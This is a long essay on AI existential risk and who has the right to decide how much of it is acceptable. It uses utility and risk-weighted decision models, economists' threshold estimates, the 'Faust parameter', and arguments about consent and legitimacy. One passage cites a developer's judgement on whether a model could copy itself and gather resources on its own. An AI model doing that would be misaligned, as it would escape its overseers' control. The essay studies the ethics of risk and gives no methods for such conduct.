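# Whose values should decide how much AI risk is acceptable: majorities, powerful minorities and the legitimacy of risk

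## The question and the ideas it uses

A few companies build the most capable AI systems and a few officials oversee them, but the worst outcomes of their decisions would fall on everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public letter in 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI, as the mathematician Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Also in 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk of such a disaster at 10 to 25 percent. Philosophers use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. How much of this risk to accept in return for AI's possible benefits depends partly on facts that nobody yet knows. It also depends on what people want and fear, and the few who decide may differ in this from the many who bear the risk. Should such a difference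 in values change the decision, and who has the right to make it?

A small example of this disagreement appeared in the summer of 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. A contributor who writes as YonatanK, a software developer with a graduate degree in applied moral and political philosophy, offered a $500 bounty for serious engagement with what he called asymmetric AI risk. In this scenario, a few people control an AI that does exactly what they want, and they want to kill the rest of humanity. He complained that people who study AI risk had defined existential risk by the fate of the species, and so had overlooked a disaster in which a small group survives. For an average person, that disaster would mean dying along with their children and nearly everyone they know.

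Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, who had earlier written *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* with Denkenberger, replied that an AI that kills him, his friends and his relatives does to them what ageing will do anyway. He wrote that the only further loss is future generations. YonatanK answered that most people do not think of ageing as a risk, but very much fear that someone will kill them and their families. He called this a fact about fundamental values, and thought that differences in such values matter greatly when they lie "between large majorities and empowered minorities".

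Turchin kept his position. He wants to live indefinitely and wishes the same for everyone, so the survival of civilisation for billions of years matters to him personally. YonatanK then asked whether people should prefer annihilation by a few immortal controllers to natural death in a world without advanced AI. Turchin said no. He considered both bad, and thought that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have the wrong goals if it failed to give immortality to everyone, including the dead. YonatanK later paid him $175 of the bounty for "valuable forthrightness".

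Neither man offered evidence of what most people want. Their values are closer than their tone suggests, since both condemn the massacre. They disagree about how bad an ordinary death is and what AI will do. Turchin expects that anyone who survives the arrival of powerful AI will be practically immortal, while YonatanK had argued earlier that the average person should expect to die whether or not the technology works as its makers intend. Because they disagree about both values and predictions, it helps to have tools for separating the two.

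### Utility and probability

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly a person prefers it. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the decision whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Its figures are easiest to follow if we assign them to two walkers, Ada and Ben.

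| | Dry, carrying umbrella | Wet | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

Ada should take the umbrella and Ben should leave it. They accept the same forecast and rank the three outcomes in the same order, but getting soaked bothers Ben less. This is a value disagreement, one that would remain if both sides agreed on all the facts and probabilities. If Ada came to believe that the chance of rain was only 40 percent, leaving the umbrella would be worth 6 to her, and she would leave it too, with her preferences unchanged. A dispute over whether the true figure is 40 or 60 percent is a belief disagreement.

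The same numbers give each walker a threshold. Ada will go without an umbrella up to a 50 percent chance of rain and Ben up to about 67 percent, so their difference in values affects what they do only when the forecast falls between the two. For AI, the acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still favour going ahead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named it the "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström declines to state his, but judges the present risk to be well into double digits. A person with Aaronson's threshold would want AI development to stop if they accepted Häggström's estimate, but not if they put the risk at 1 percent.

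Utility in this sense can include concern for others, as it does for a parent who would rather die than lose a child. If it measures only a person's own preferences, there is no basis for treating Ada's 10 as equal to Ben's 10, which is a problem for any attempt to add up what humanity wants.

### What "different values" can mean

People may differ in how much they want the benefits of AI. If AI could end ageing, Turchin would gain what he wants most, while someone content with a normal lifespan would gain much less. That person has less reason to accept the risk, even if both fear extinction equally.

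Attitude to risk is something else, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin-flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy every cup as much as the last, but gives up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large prize. Standard expected utility theory has to treat them alike, as people for whom the second cup is worth less. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative keeps them apart. For a gamble with two outcomes it takes the utility of the worse one and adds a fraction of the gap between worse and better:

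value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes how much weight the person gives to uncertain gains. If r(p) equals p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) might be p², so an even chance counts as only a quarter. The drinker who loves every cup equally then values the coin-flip at 0.25 × 2, or half a cup, and takes the one certain cup instead. Similarly, a person may strongly want all the benefits AI could bring and still refuse the bet.

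People also disagree about whose welfare counts. Häggström supposes that a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, and using that figure raises the total to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and does not rest his case on them. Those who hold a person-affecting view judge outcomes by their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so they leave out most of those future lives. An impersonal view also counts lives whose existence depends on our choice. Some people would add the welfare of machines.

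The last difference concerns what counts as a loss. Another participant in the LessWrong thread granted that a tyrant might use AI to wipe out most of humanity, but expected the survivors to rebuild. They therefore called this an existential risk not for humanity but "just for me and everyone I know". This way of counting losses troubled YonatanK. Successionists go further and hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, which most people would call the ultimate catastrophe.

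These four differences are about values, not probability. Two people could agree on all four and still disagree about the next AI model because one puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. Test results and track records can narrow a gap between forecasts, but they don't give anyone a reason to care more about people who may live in a million years. People who disagree about values need ethical argument, or a procedure they can all accept while they continue to disagree.

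### A complaint made in two directions

Many recent critics accuse AI developers of taking too much risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and described the rush to self-improving superintelligence as "gambling with our lives", as Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon says Anthropic believes it is the only responsible laboratory and is racing to build superintelligence first for that reason. Torres (2026) made the criticism political in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, arguing that the companies deploy extremely dangerous technology "without the consent of the people".

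Others make a similar complaint about people who warn of AI risk, particularly those in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. They especially criticize its longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future are among the most important features of our actions today. The technology executive Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, accuses the movement of trying to restrict Americans' access to AI to serve priorities he considers odd, such as valuing countless future generations as much as one's own children. He likens its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small cadre that claims special insight into the future and expects everyone else to comply. The Trump administration has also attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's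 AI villain*, reports that critics call these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. Some scholars of existential risk, whose politics are quite different, have made a related point. Among them are Cremer and Kemp, who find in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant approach does not represent the values of most human beings.

Coxon fears that the few will go too fast, while Sankar fears that they will hold everyone else back. An objection to minority rule is therefore not enough to determine how much risk is acceptable. The groups being criticized also overlap. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, faults effective altruism both for its closeness to AI companies and for its openness to handing the future to AI.

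One weakness in Sankar's version is its assumption that caution about AI rests on longtermist values. People can favour caution for other reasons. Häggström, who has some sympathy for longtermism, now considers it an "impractical detour" here, since someone who fears that AI may kill her and her family by 2030 needs no theory about distant generations. If he is also right that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the AI race, as polls suggest, then longtermists and ordinary citizens favour much the same policy for different reasons. Sankar could still object to how longtermists gained their influence, but that objection would concern who decides rather than the policy itself.

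### A good decision and the right to make it

Häggström begins his essay with a passenger and his two closest family members in a taxi. A canal bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car, and in real life the family would decline.

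Häggström wrote this in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and compared the driver with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Everyone in the taxi knows the probability, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger for AI, in both potential gains and potential losses. The driver also asked for permission, whereas Altman had sought it from few or none of the world's eight billion people. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver.

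The story raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether jumping the bridge is a good bet, and whether the driver may impose it on his passengers. The jump is a bad bet whoever decides on it. It would be foolish even if every passenger knew the odds and agreed, though the driver would then have wronged nobody in the car. If he jumped without asking and landed safely, the family would arrive early, but he would still have risked lives he had no right to risk. If one passenger were having a heart attack and arriving five minutes sooner might save her, the bet might be a good one, but it would still be unclear whether the driver could impose it on the others.

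Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm that they have not chosen. Someone who eats butter every day risks his own heart, while a company that builds a liquefied gas terminal puts the whole town at risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, uses much the same examples to explain why imposed risks cause more ethical controversy than chosen ones. Utilitarianism judges acts by total welfare. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* counts it a problem for the theory that it treats exposing another person to a serious danger for some gain as morally the same as exposing oneself for that gain. But a ban on all imposed risk would forbid ordinary activities such as making toast, which people do without asking their neighbours even though toasters sometimes start fires.

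Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whether or not the decision is a good one. Bagg and Knight (2014) write in *Legitimacy* that the most general form of the question is why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. A teacher may set her class homework, but a stranger may not, even if the stranger's exercise is better. Political philosophers apply the same distinction to states. According to Philip Pettit, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a state that imposes a just social order in the wrong way is illegitimate, and a legitimate state may still be unjust. Many also distinguish authority that people merely obey from authority that has the right to rule. These ideas fit an AI company imperfectly, because it releases a product and doesn't command anyone. But it does decide how much danger other people live with,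 and being able to decide this does not give it the right to do so.

Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from. John Locke based it on the consent of the governed. Joseph Raz bases it on results. He argues that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Fabienne Peter considers the case of an elected government that fails to protect its population from a threat such as climate change, and concludes that legitimacy cannot depend on the citizens' will alone.

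Writers on AI risk draw on all of these ideas, and their answers fall into four broad views. Three concern who has the right to take the risk, while the one about living people concerns whether the risk is worth taking.

- Nobody may expose all of humanity to a serious risk of death without the agreement of those exposed.
- The public's values should settle how much risk is acceptable, through democratic institutions.
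- People now alive, who will otherwise age and die, stand to gain so much from advanced AI that a considerable risk can be in their own interest.
- A minority whose values are better than the majority's may act on them even when the majority objects.

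## How values change the level of risk a person would accept

Suppose that a powerful AI will either make everyone much better off or kill everyone, and that nobody can have the chance of the first without the risk of the second. Give death a utility of zero. If d is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead has an expected utility of (1 − d) × U(with AI), because the catastrophe adds nothing to the sum. Refusing has the utility of life as it is. A person who maximises expected utility therefore goes ahead when

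(1 − d) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The acceptable-risk threshold is the value of d at which the two sides are equal:

threshold = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Someone for whom AI would double the value of life should accept up to a 50 percent chance of death. If AI would make life only a tenth better, the threshold is about 9 percent. The threshold depends on how much AI would add to life compared with how good life already is, so people who are content with the present have a low threshold even if they would enjoy everything AI could offer.

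### Why great wealth may justify little risk

Economists often describe the value of money with utility functions that have constant relative risk aversion. A single number, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

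The numbers in this example are invented, except for today's utility. Today's consumption is 1, and AI, if all goes well, multiplies it by 20. Today's utility is 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in that year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the source of this figure. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, roughly six times average consumption of around $40,000.

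| γ | Utility of consuming c | Today | 20 times richer | Highest possible | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 | 9.00 | no limit | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.95 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.499 | 6.5 | 8% |

These three people value their present lives equally and would receive the same wealth, but they differ in how much that wealth is worth to them. The second person's utility can never rise above 7, and a 20-fold increase in consumption already brings it to 6.95, so infinite wealth would raise this person's threshold only from 13.7 to 14.3 percent. The person with logarithmic utility gains another 3 units from every further 20-fold increase and would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite wealth.

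Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 for the curve and report that most estimates for individuals lie above 1. A value of 1.5 gives a threshold of 21 percent in the example. But they warn that the same number describes how people spread their spending over time, and nobody knows whether it also describes their attitude to extinction. How people save is therefore weak evidence of how much risk of human extinction they would accept.

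### Jones's estimates

In Jones's first model, people can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. They decide in advance how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as the gain, 10 percent of consumption, exceeds the expected loss, 1 percent of the value of a year of life. At first a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss is only 6 percent of consumption and they should run the AI. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten years' consumption.

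With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and they have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after about two and a half years and a 2 percent risk. If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the first year's expected loss is 12 percent of consumption, and none of them should switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both danger figures. Still, they show how a small disagreement about the danger can matter more than a large difference in values, because one more percentage point of annual risk moves the person with logarithmic utility from 40 years of AI to none.

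The model also includes economic growth only while the AI runs. Tom Houlden, in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is not running. For a person with nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15.

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start and treats adopting AI as a single, permanent choice. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or consumption becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. The whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

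| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The cut-offs for infinite consumption are lower than the 14 and 8 percent in the earlier example because people who refuse AI still get richer, only more slowly. This ordinary growth reduces the cut-off to exactly half when γ is 2 and to a third when γ is 3.

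Longer lives raise the threshold far more than wealth does for anyone with γ at 2 or above. Wealth can improve a year only so much, but a second century of good years can be worth nearly as much as the first. The calculation discounts future years by 2 percent annually, with one percentage point for impatience and one for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which makes the same stream of years worth a third more. That gain alone justifies a risk of 25 percent, even if AI adds nothing to anyone's consumption. Turchin's wish to live indefinitely could therefore raise his threshold far more than a wish for wealth.

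Rich people should also accept less risk than poor people. In the 20-fold example with γ at 2, a person who consumes half the average would accept a risk of up to 28 percent, while a person who consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.4 percent. Jones likewise concludes that people in the poorest countries would be more willing than the rich to gamble their lives on higher living standards. So if money were the only benefit, AI company executives should be among the most cautious people. If they accept more risk than others do, there must be another explanation, such as a utility curve that bends less than most people's, hopes of long life or scientific discovery, or a lower estimate of the danger.

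Growiec and Prettner obtain much more extreme results from a similar calculation. They consider how much risk a benevolent planner acting for humanity would accept if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. With γ at 1.5 the figure is 0.28 percent, and with γ at 2 it is only about one in 87,000. The last two figures are much lower than Jones's partly because Growiec and Prettner place a higher value on life today. They set zero utility at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration, and the planner has almost nothing left to gain from further growth. Such a high value of life is hard to believe,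 and Jones's cut-offs are more plausible, though both sets of results fall steeply as γ rises.

Even Jones's cut-offs may be too high. He treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner offer an explanation in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025): people who care about more than themselves can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, and extinction removes that protection. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

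### Caution that utility leaves out

All of these thresholds assume that people maximise expected utility. Buchak's theory also allows a person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes. With death at zero, her formula changes the rule to

r(1 − d) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

where r is the person's weighting of the chance of survival. For the cautious person whose r(p) is p², the thresholds in the 20-fold example fall from 33, 14 and 8 percent to 18, 7 and 4 percent. Two people can want the benefits of AI equally, agree on the danger, and still have thresholds that differ by a factor of about two.

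A more sharply curved utility function cannot account for some preferences that Buchak's theory permits. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example of a person who prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98 percent chance of the small benefit, a 1 percent chance of a large one and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 1 percent chance of the large benefit to a 2 percent chance of the small one. Many people find both preferences reasonable. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 2 percent of the small benefit's utility to exceed 1 percent of the large one's, and the second requires the opposite. Buchak's theory permits both because it gives special weight to certainty.

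Caution of this kind lowers the acceptable risk of extinction as long as extinction is the worst possible outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) considers futures that would be worse. He models four possibilities and measures their value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
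|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness for 10 billion people at a time | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery for 10 billion people at a time | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can fund either a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 or one that raises it by the same amount through a painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other possible futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, preventing extinction is far better, because a happy future is a hundred times likelier than a miserable one. The expected value of donating to prevent extinction is about a billion years of very happy life, whereas saving a hundred small children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life.

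Buchak's weighting can reverse this. If we apply p² to Pettigrew's figures, the chance of the happy future counts as one in 10 billion, while the chance of the miserable future counts as about one in 5 million. The miserable future now gets about 2,000 times as much weight as the happy one, and the middling future is not valuable enough to make up the difference. A donor with this attitude to risk does better by making extinction more likely, since that makes the long misery less likely.

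Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not cautious. He suggests that a moral choice should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, perhaps with extra weight on the cautious. According to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Buchak similarly thinks that choices mainly affecting future people should be highly risk-avoidant by default. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a refutation of the longtermists' theory of value, or of judging acts by their consequences, and he is agnostic about which lesson to draw.

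Kowalczyk and Venkatesh replied in the same issue of *The Monist* that even someone who fears a miserable future above all should prefer preventing the causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, to extinction, because prevention makes good futures more likely. They also argue that a painless extinction is unrealistic. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that his project would need everyone to comply, and the methods that might work, such as a great-power war, could make lasting misery more likely. This is a convincing answer to anyone considering the second charity, but it does not refute the ranking behind Pettigrew's argument. People who think some futures are worse than death will still want to know whether AI makes those futures more or less likely, and a low chance of extinction is not enough to make AI acceptable to them.

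They also dispute that a decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone affected, unless an elected representative or a legal proxy is making it. For future people, the idea may not give an answer. In one of their cases, a parent can have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or a different child later who is certain to be merely satisfied. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

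Pettigrew supports his principle with the case of a hiking leader who must decide in bad weather whether to keep climbing with others roped to her. She cannot consult them but knows that some are cautious. Most of us think she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that this intuition is common and explain it by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also covers a surgeon who performs a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is. The surgeon seems to do nothing wrong. If Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right, the leader's duty to turn back depends less on how much risk the climbers would accept than on whether they agreed to the danger.

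### Future generations and the dangers of waiting

Counting future generations does not change the level of risk a person should accept if AI would improve every life by the same proportion, because the larger number of people multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Population size cancels out of Jones's first model for this reason.

The threshold falls when future people have more to lose from AI than to gain from it. Suppose that later generations would eventually obtain all of AI's benefits by a slower and safer route. Extinction would still cost them everything, while success today would bring them nothing extra. If F is the value of their lives, we can add it to both outcomes in which humanity survives:

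threshold = [U(with AI) − U(without AI)] / [U(with AI) + F]

In the 20-fold example with γ at 2, a person who sets F at zero accepts a risk of up to 14 percent. If they instead value the future at a hundred times the present lives at stake, F is 600 and the threshold drops to 0.16 percent. A person-affecting view and an impersonal view of the same AI, with the same odds, can therefore lead to thresholds almost ninety times apart.

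Discount rates have a similar effect. Growiec and Prettner ask how many years of rapid growth their planner would need to accept certain extinction afterwards. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, 196 years are enough. At 0.2 percent, which gives distant centuries much more weight, the planner needs 3,567 years.

Concern for the future raises the acceptable risk if AI is the only way to a larger or longer-lived population. When Jones lowers his discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption, with γ at 2, falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives too. Part of the rise comes from continued population growth, since births continue while deaths fall. With a fixed number of births each year, no discounting and unchanged consumption,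 doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

The acceptable risk then depends heavily on how we value additional people. In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if each additional person counts in full, but 8 percent if additional people count for less and less. An impersonal view therefore does not guarantee caution. People who hold it must also judge whether humanity could reach a great future without taking the risk now.

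A person can favor caution without caring much about the distant future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income each year on reducing AI risk is justified under most of his assumptions, even if future generations count for nothing. People would already pay a great deal to avoid a 1 percent risk of their own death.

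Refusing AI may carry a risk of its own. Let b be the probability that war, disease or some other danger will destroy humanity if we do without AI, and suppose that a successful AI would remove that danger. The rule becomes

threshold = 1 − (1 − b) × U(without AI) / U(with AI)

If b is 10 percent, the person with γ at 2 who ignores future generations should accept a 22 percent risk, up from 14 percent. The threshold rises more for the person who gives the future a hundred times the weight, from 0.16 percent to about 10 percent, because saving humanity from other dangers is worth almost any risk smaller than those dangers. This argument assumes that AI protects us from those dangers. If war and disease would threaten humanity just as much after AI arrives, b appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

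The level of risk a person would accept also depends on whether the alternative is to refuse AI forever or only to wait. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and research reduces the risk from AI by a tenth each year. When the AI risk is 20 percent, a year's delay removes 2 percentage points of it and adds only about 0.1. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should keep waiting until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Someone who cares only about their own survival also has to count ageing among the other dangers. If they face a 1 percent chance of dying each year and expect AI to end ageing, they should wait only until the AI risk is about 9 percent. Nick Bostrom's models of life expectancy explore this trade-off for people now alive.

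### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's 2 percent is the risk he might accept for the sake of knowledge alone. He coined the term "Faust parameter" in February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Someone who also hoped for longer lives or an end to poverty could reasonably have a higher threshold for AI as a whole.

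Some readers mistook the number for Aaronson's forecast. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he did give a forecast, and it happened to be the same number. He saw about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He also thought that, even without AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much higher than 2 percent, from nuclear war, climate change or something else. He therefore favoured going ahead, with "extreme caution".

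Häggström applies the Faust parameter to AI development as a whole and warns against applying it to one product at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, the same reasoning would seem to permit 2 percent for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he notes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49.3 percent. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over those 35 releases, each could carry only about 0.06 percent, or one chance in 1,700. Competing companies would have to share the 2 percent total, although none of them controls what the others release.

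The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger lies mostly in a single unknown, such as whether current methods can control superhuman AI, the total risk could be well below what multiplication gives. Surviving the early releases would not settle that question, though, since those models may have been too weak to do much harm.

How strictly expected utility limits repeated gambles depends on the utility function. Suppose AI offers one 20-fold increase in consumption after another, and a person accepts each at the highest risk they can justify. With γ at 2, the first threshold is 14 percent and the second only 0.7 percent, because the first success leaves so little to gain. The total risk never exceeds one in seven, however many offers follow. With logarithmic utility, the thresholds are 33 percent, 25 percent, 20 percent and so on. Each gamble is acceptable by the person's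 own standard, but the chance of surviving them all shrinks towards zero. harsimony finds a similar danger in rules that count every additional person in full, because a society that applied them repeatedly would ensure its own ruin. Anyone who wants humanity to last must limit the risk of the whole series, which means the risk they accept at each step has to keep shrinking.

In practice, a few people may set that limit for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders or the heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect from these leaders' public appearances and careers that they have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. That is thin evidence of anyone's preferences. But if an executive would accept a risk of up to 33 percent and a citizen only 2 percent, and both put the risk from the next system at 10 percent, the executive can consistently want to build it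 and the citizen can consistently want to stop it. Averaging their limits would require a reason to weigh their preferences that way. The limits describe what each person would choose, but don't give either of them the right to choose for the other.

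## The view that a risk to everyone needs the agreement of those exposed

The executive with the 33 percent limit may accept a 10 percent chance of death for herself without wronging anyone. If she builds the system, she also imposes that risk on the citizen. People who think the risk requires consent say she may not do this without his agreement, however good the odds look to her. She may know more than he does and have nobler hopes for AI, but a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she would gladly have the operation herself.

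If that is right, each person's own threshold limits what others may do to that person, so nobody has to find the correct threshold or average people's thresholds. It would then matter if developers' values differed from the public's, even if the developers' values were sensible.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that the two sides in disputes about technology often address different questions. Defenders of nuclear power stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a calamity at all. The two sides in disputes about AI differ in the same way, over the two questions from the taxi story.

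Hansson supports this concern for individuals with the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. Only one repairman is competent to stop the leak, and he would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one man to so much danger. The example is less persuasive than it looks, since none of the neighbours agreed to breathe the gas either. Still, it shows that a sum of expected deaths leaves out who bears the danger and whether they accepted it.

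### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

If a company builds a dangerous AI and nothing goes wrong, it is hard to say what anyone has lost. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reviews the work of the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who argues that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose experience shows that a toxin in workplace air gives a quarter of exposed men a severe lung disease. Each man either has the traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them, and each man's 25 percent risk reflects our ignorance of which men have them. Perry still thinks that exposing the men can infringe their rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in health itself. John Oberdiek agrees that risks are not harms, but he locates the wrong in a loss of autonomy, which people can suffer even if no harm follows.

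If a probability only measures ignorance, what a person may do could depend on either the evidence or the hidden facts. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She concludes that she ought not to have caused the death, but was permitted to turn on the stove. For Thomson, what someone ought to do depends on the actual facts, even if they are discovered only afterwards. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Oberdiek rejects this view. He judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and holds that people must take reasonable care to investigate before they act.

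The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a real case in which the two standards give different answers. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, and three studied the question more closely. As Häggström recounts, they found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The report is dated 1946, so it may not reflect exactly what the project's leaders knew when they went ahead.

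A risk should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because people can act only on what they are able to find out. By that standard, a few officials and scientists accepted a small chance of killing everyone on Earth when they went ahead with the first atomic bomb test, and they asked none of the people exposed. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the test did not in fact risk extinction. But if only the facts counted, nobody could criticize a reckless gamble whose danger turned out to be imaginary.

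Häggström sees a parallel between the nuclear test and OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that these risks needed further research. The nuclear test shows only that a small group has taken such a decision before. Wartime secrecy explains why the project's leaders did not ask the public, but does not show that they were entitled to decide. They also faced a fairly narrow question of physics, while nobody can calculate from known laws what a new kind of AI will do.

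### Paying people for the danger

Someone who exposes others to danger might offer to pay for any damage instead of asking permission first. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick starts from strong individual rights and asks why this would not be enough. One of his answers is that it would be unfair, because a payment that only makes up the victim's loss leaves all the profit with the person who caused it. A victim whose permission was necessary could have bargained for a share.

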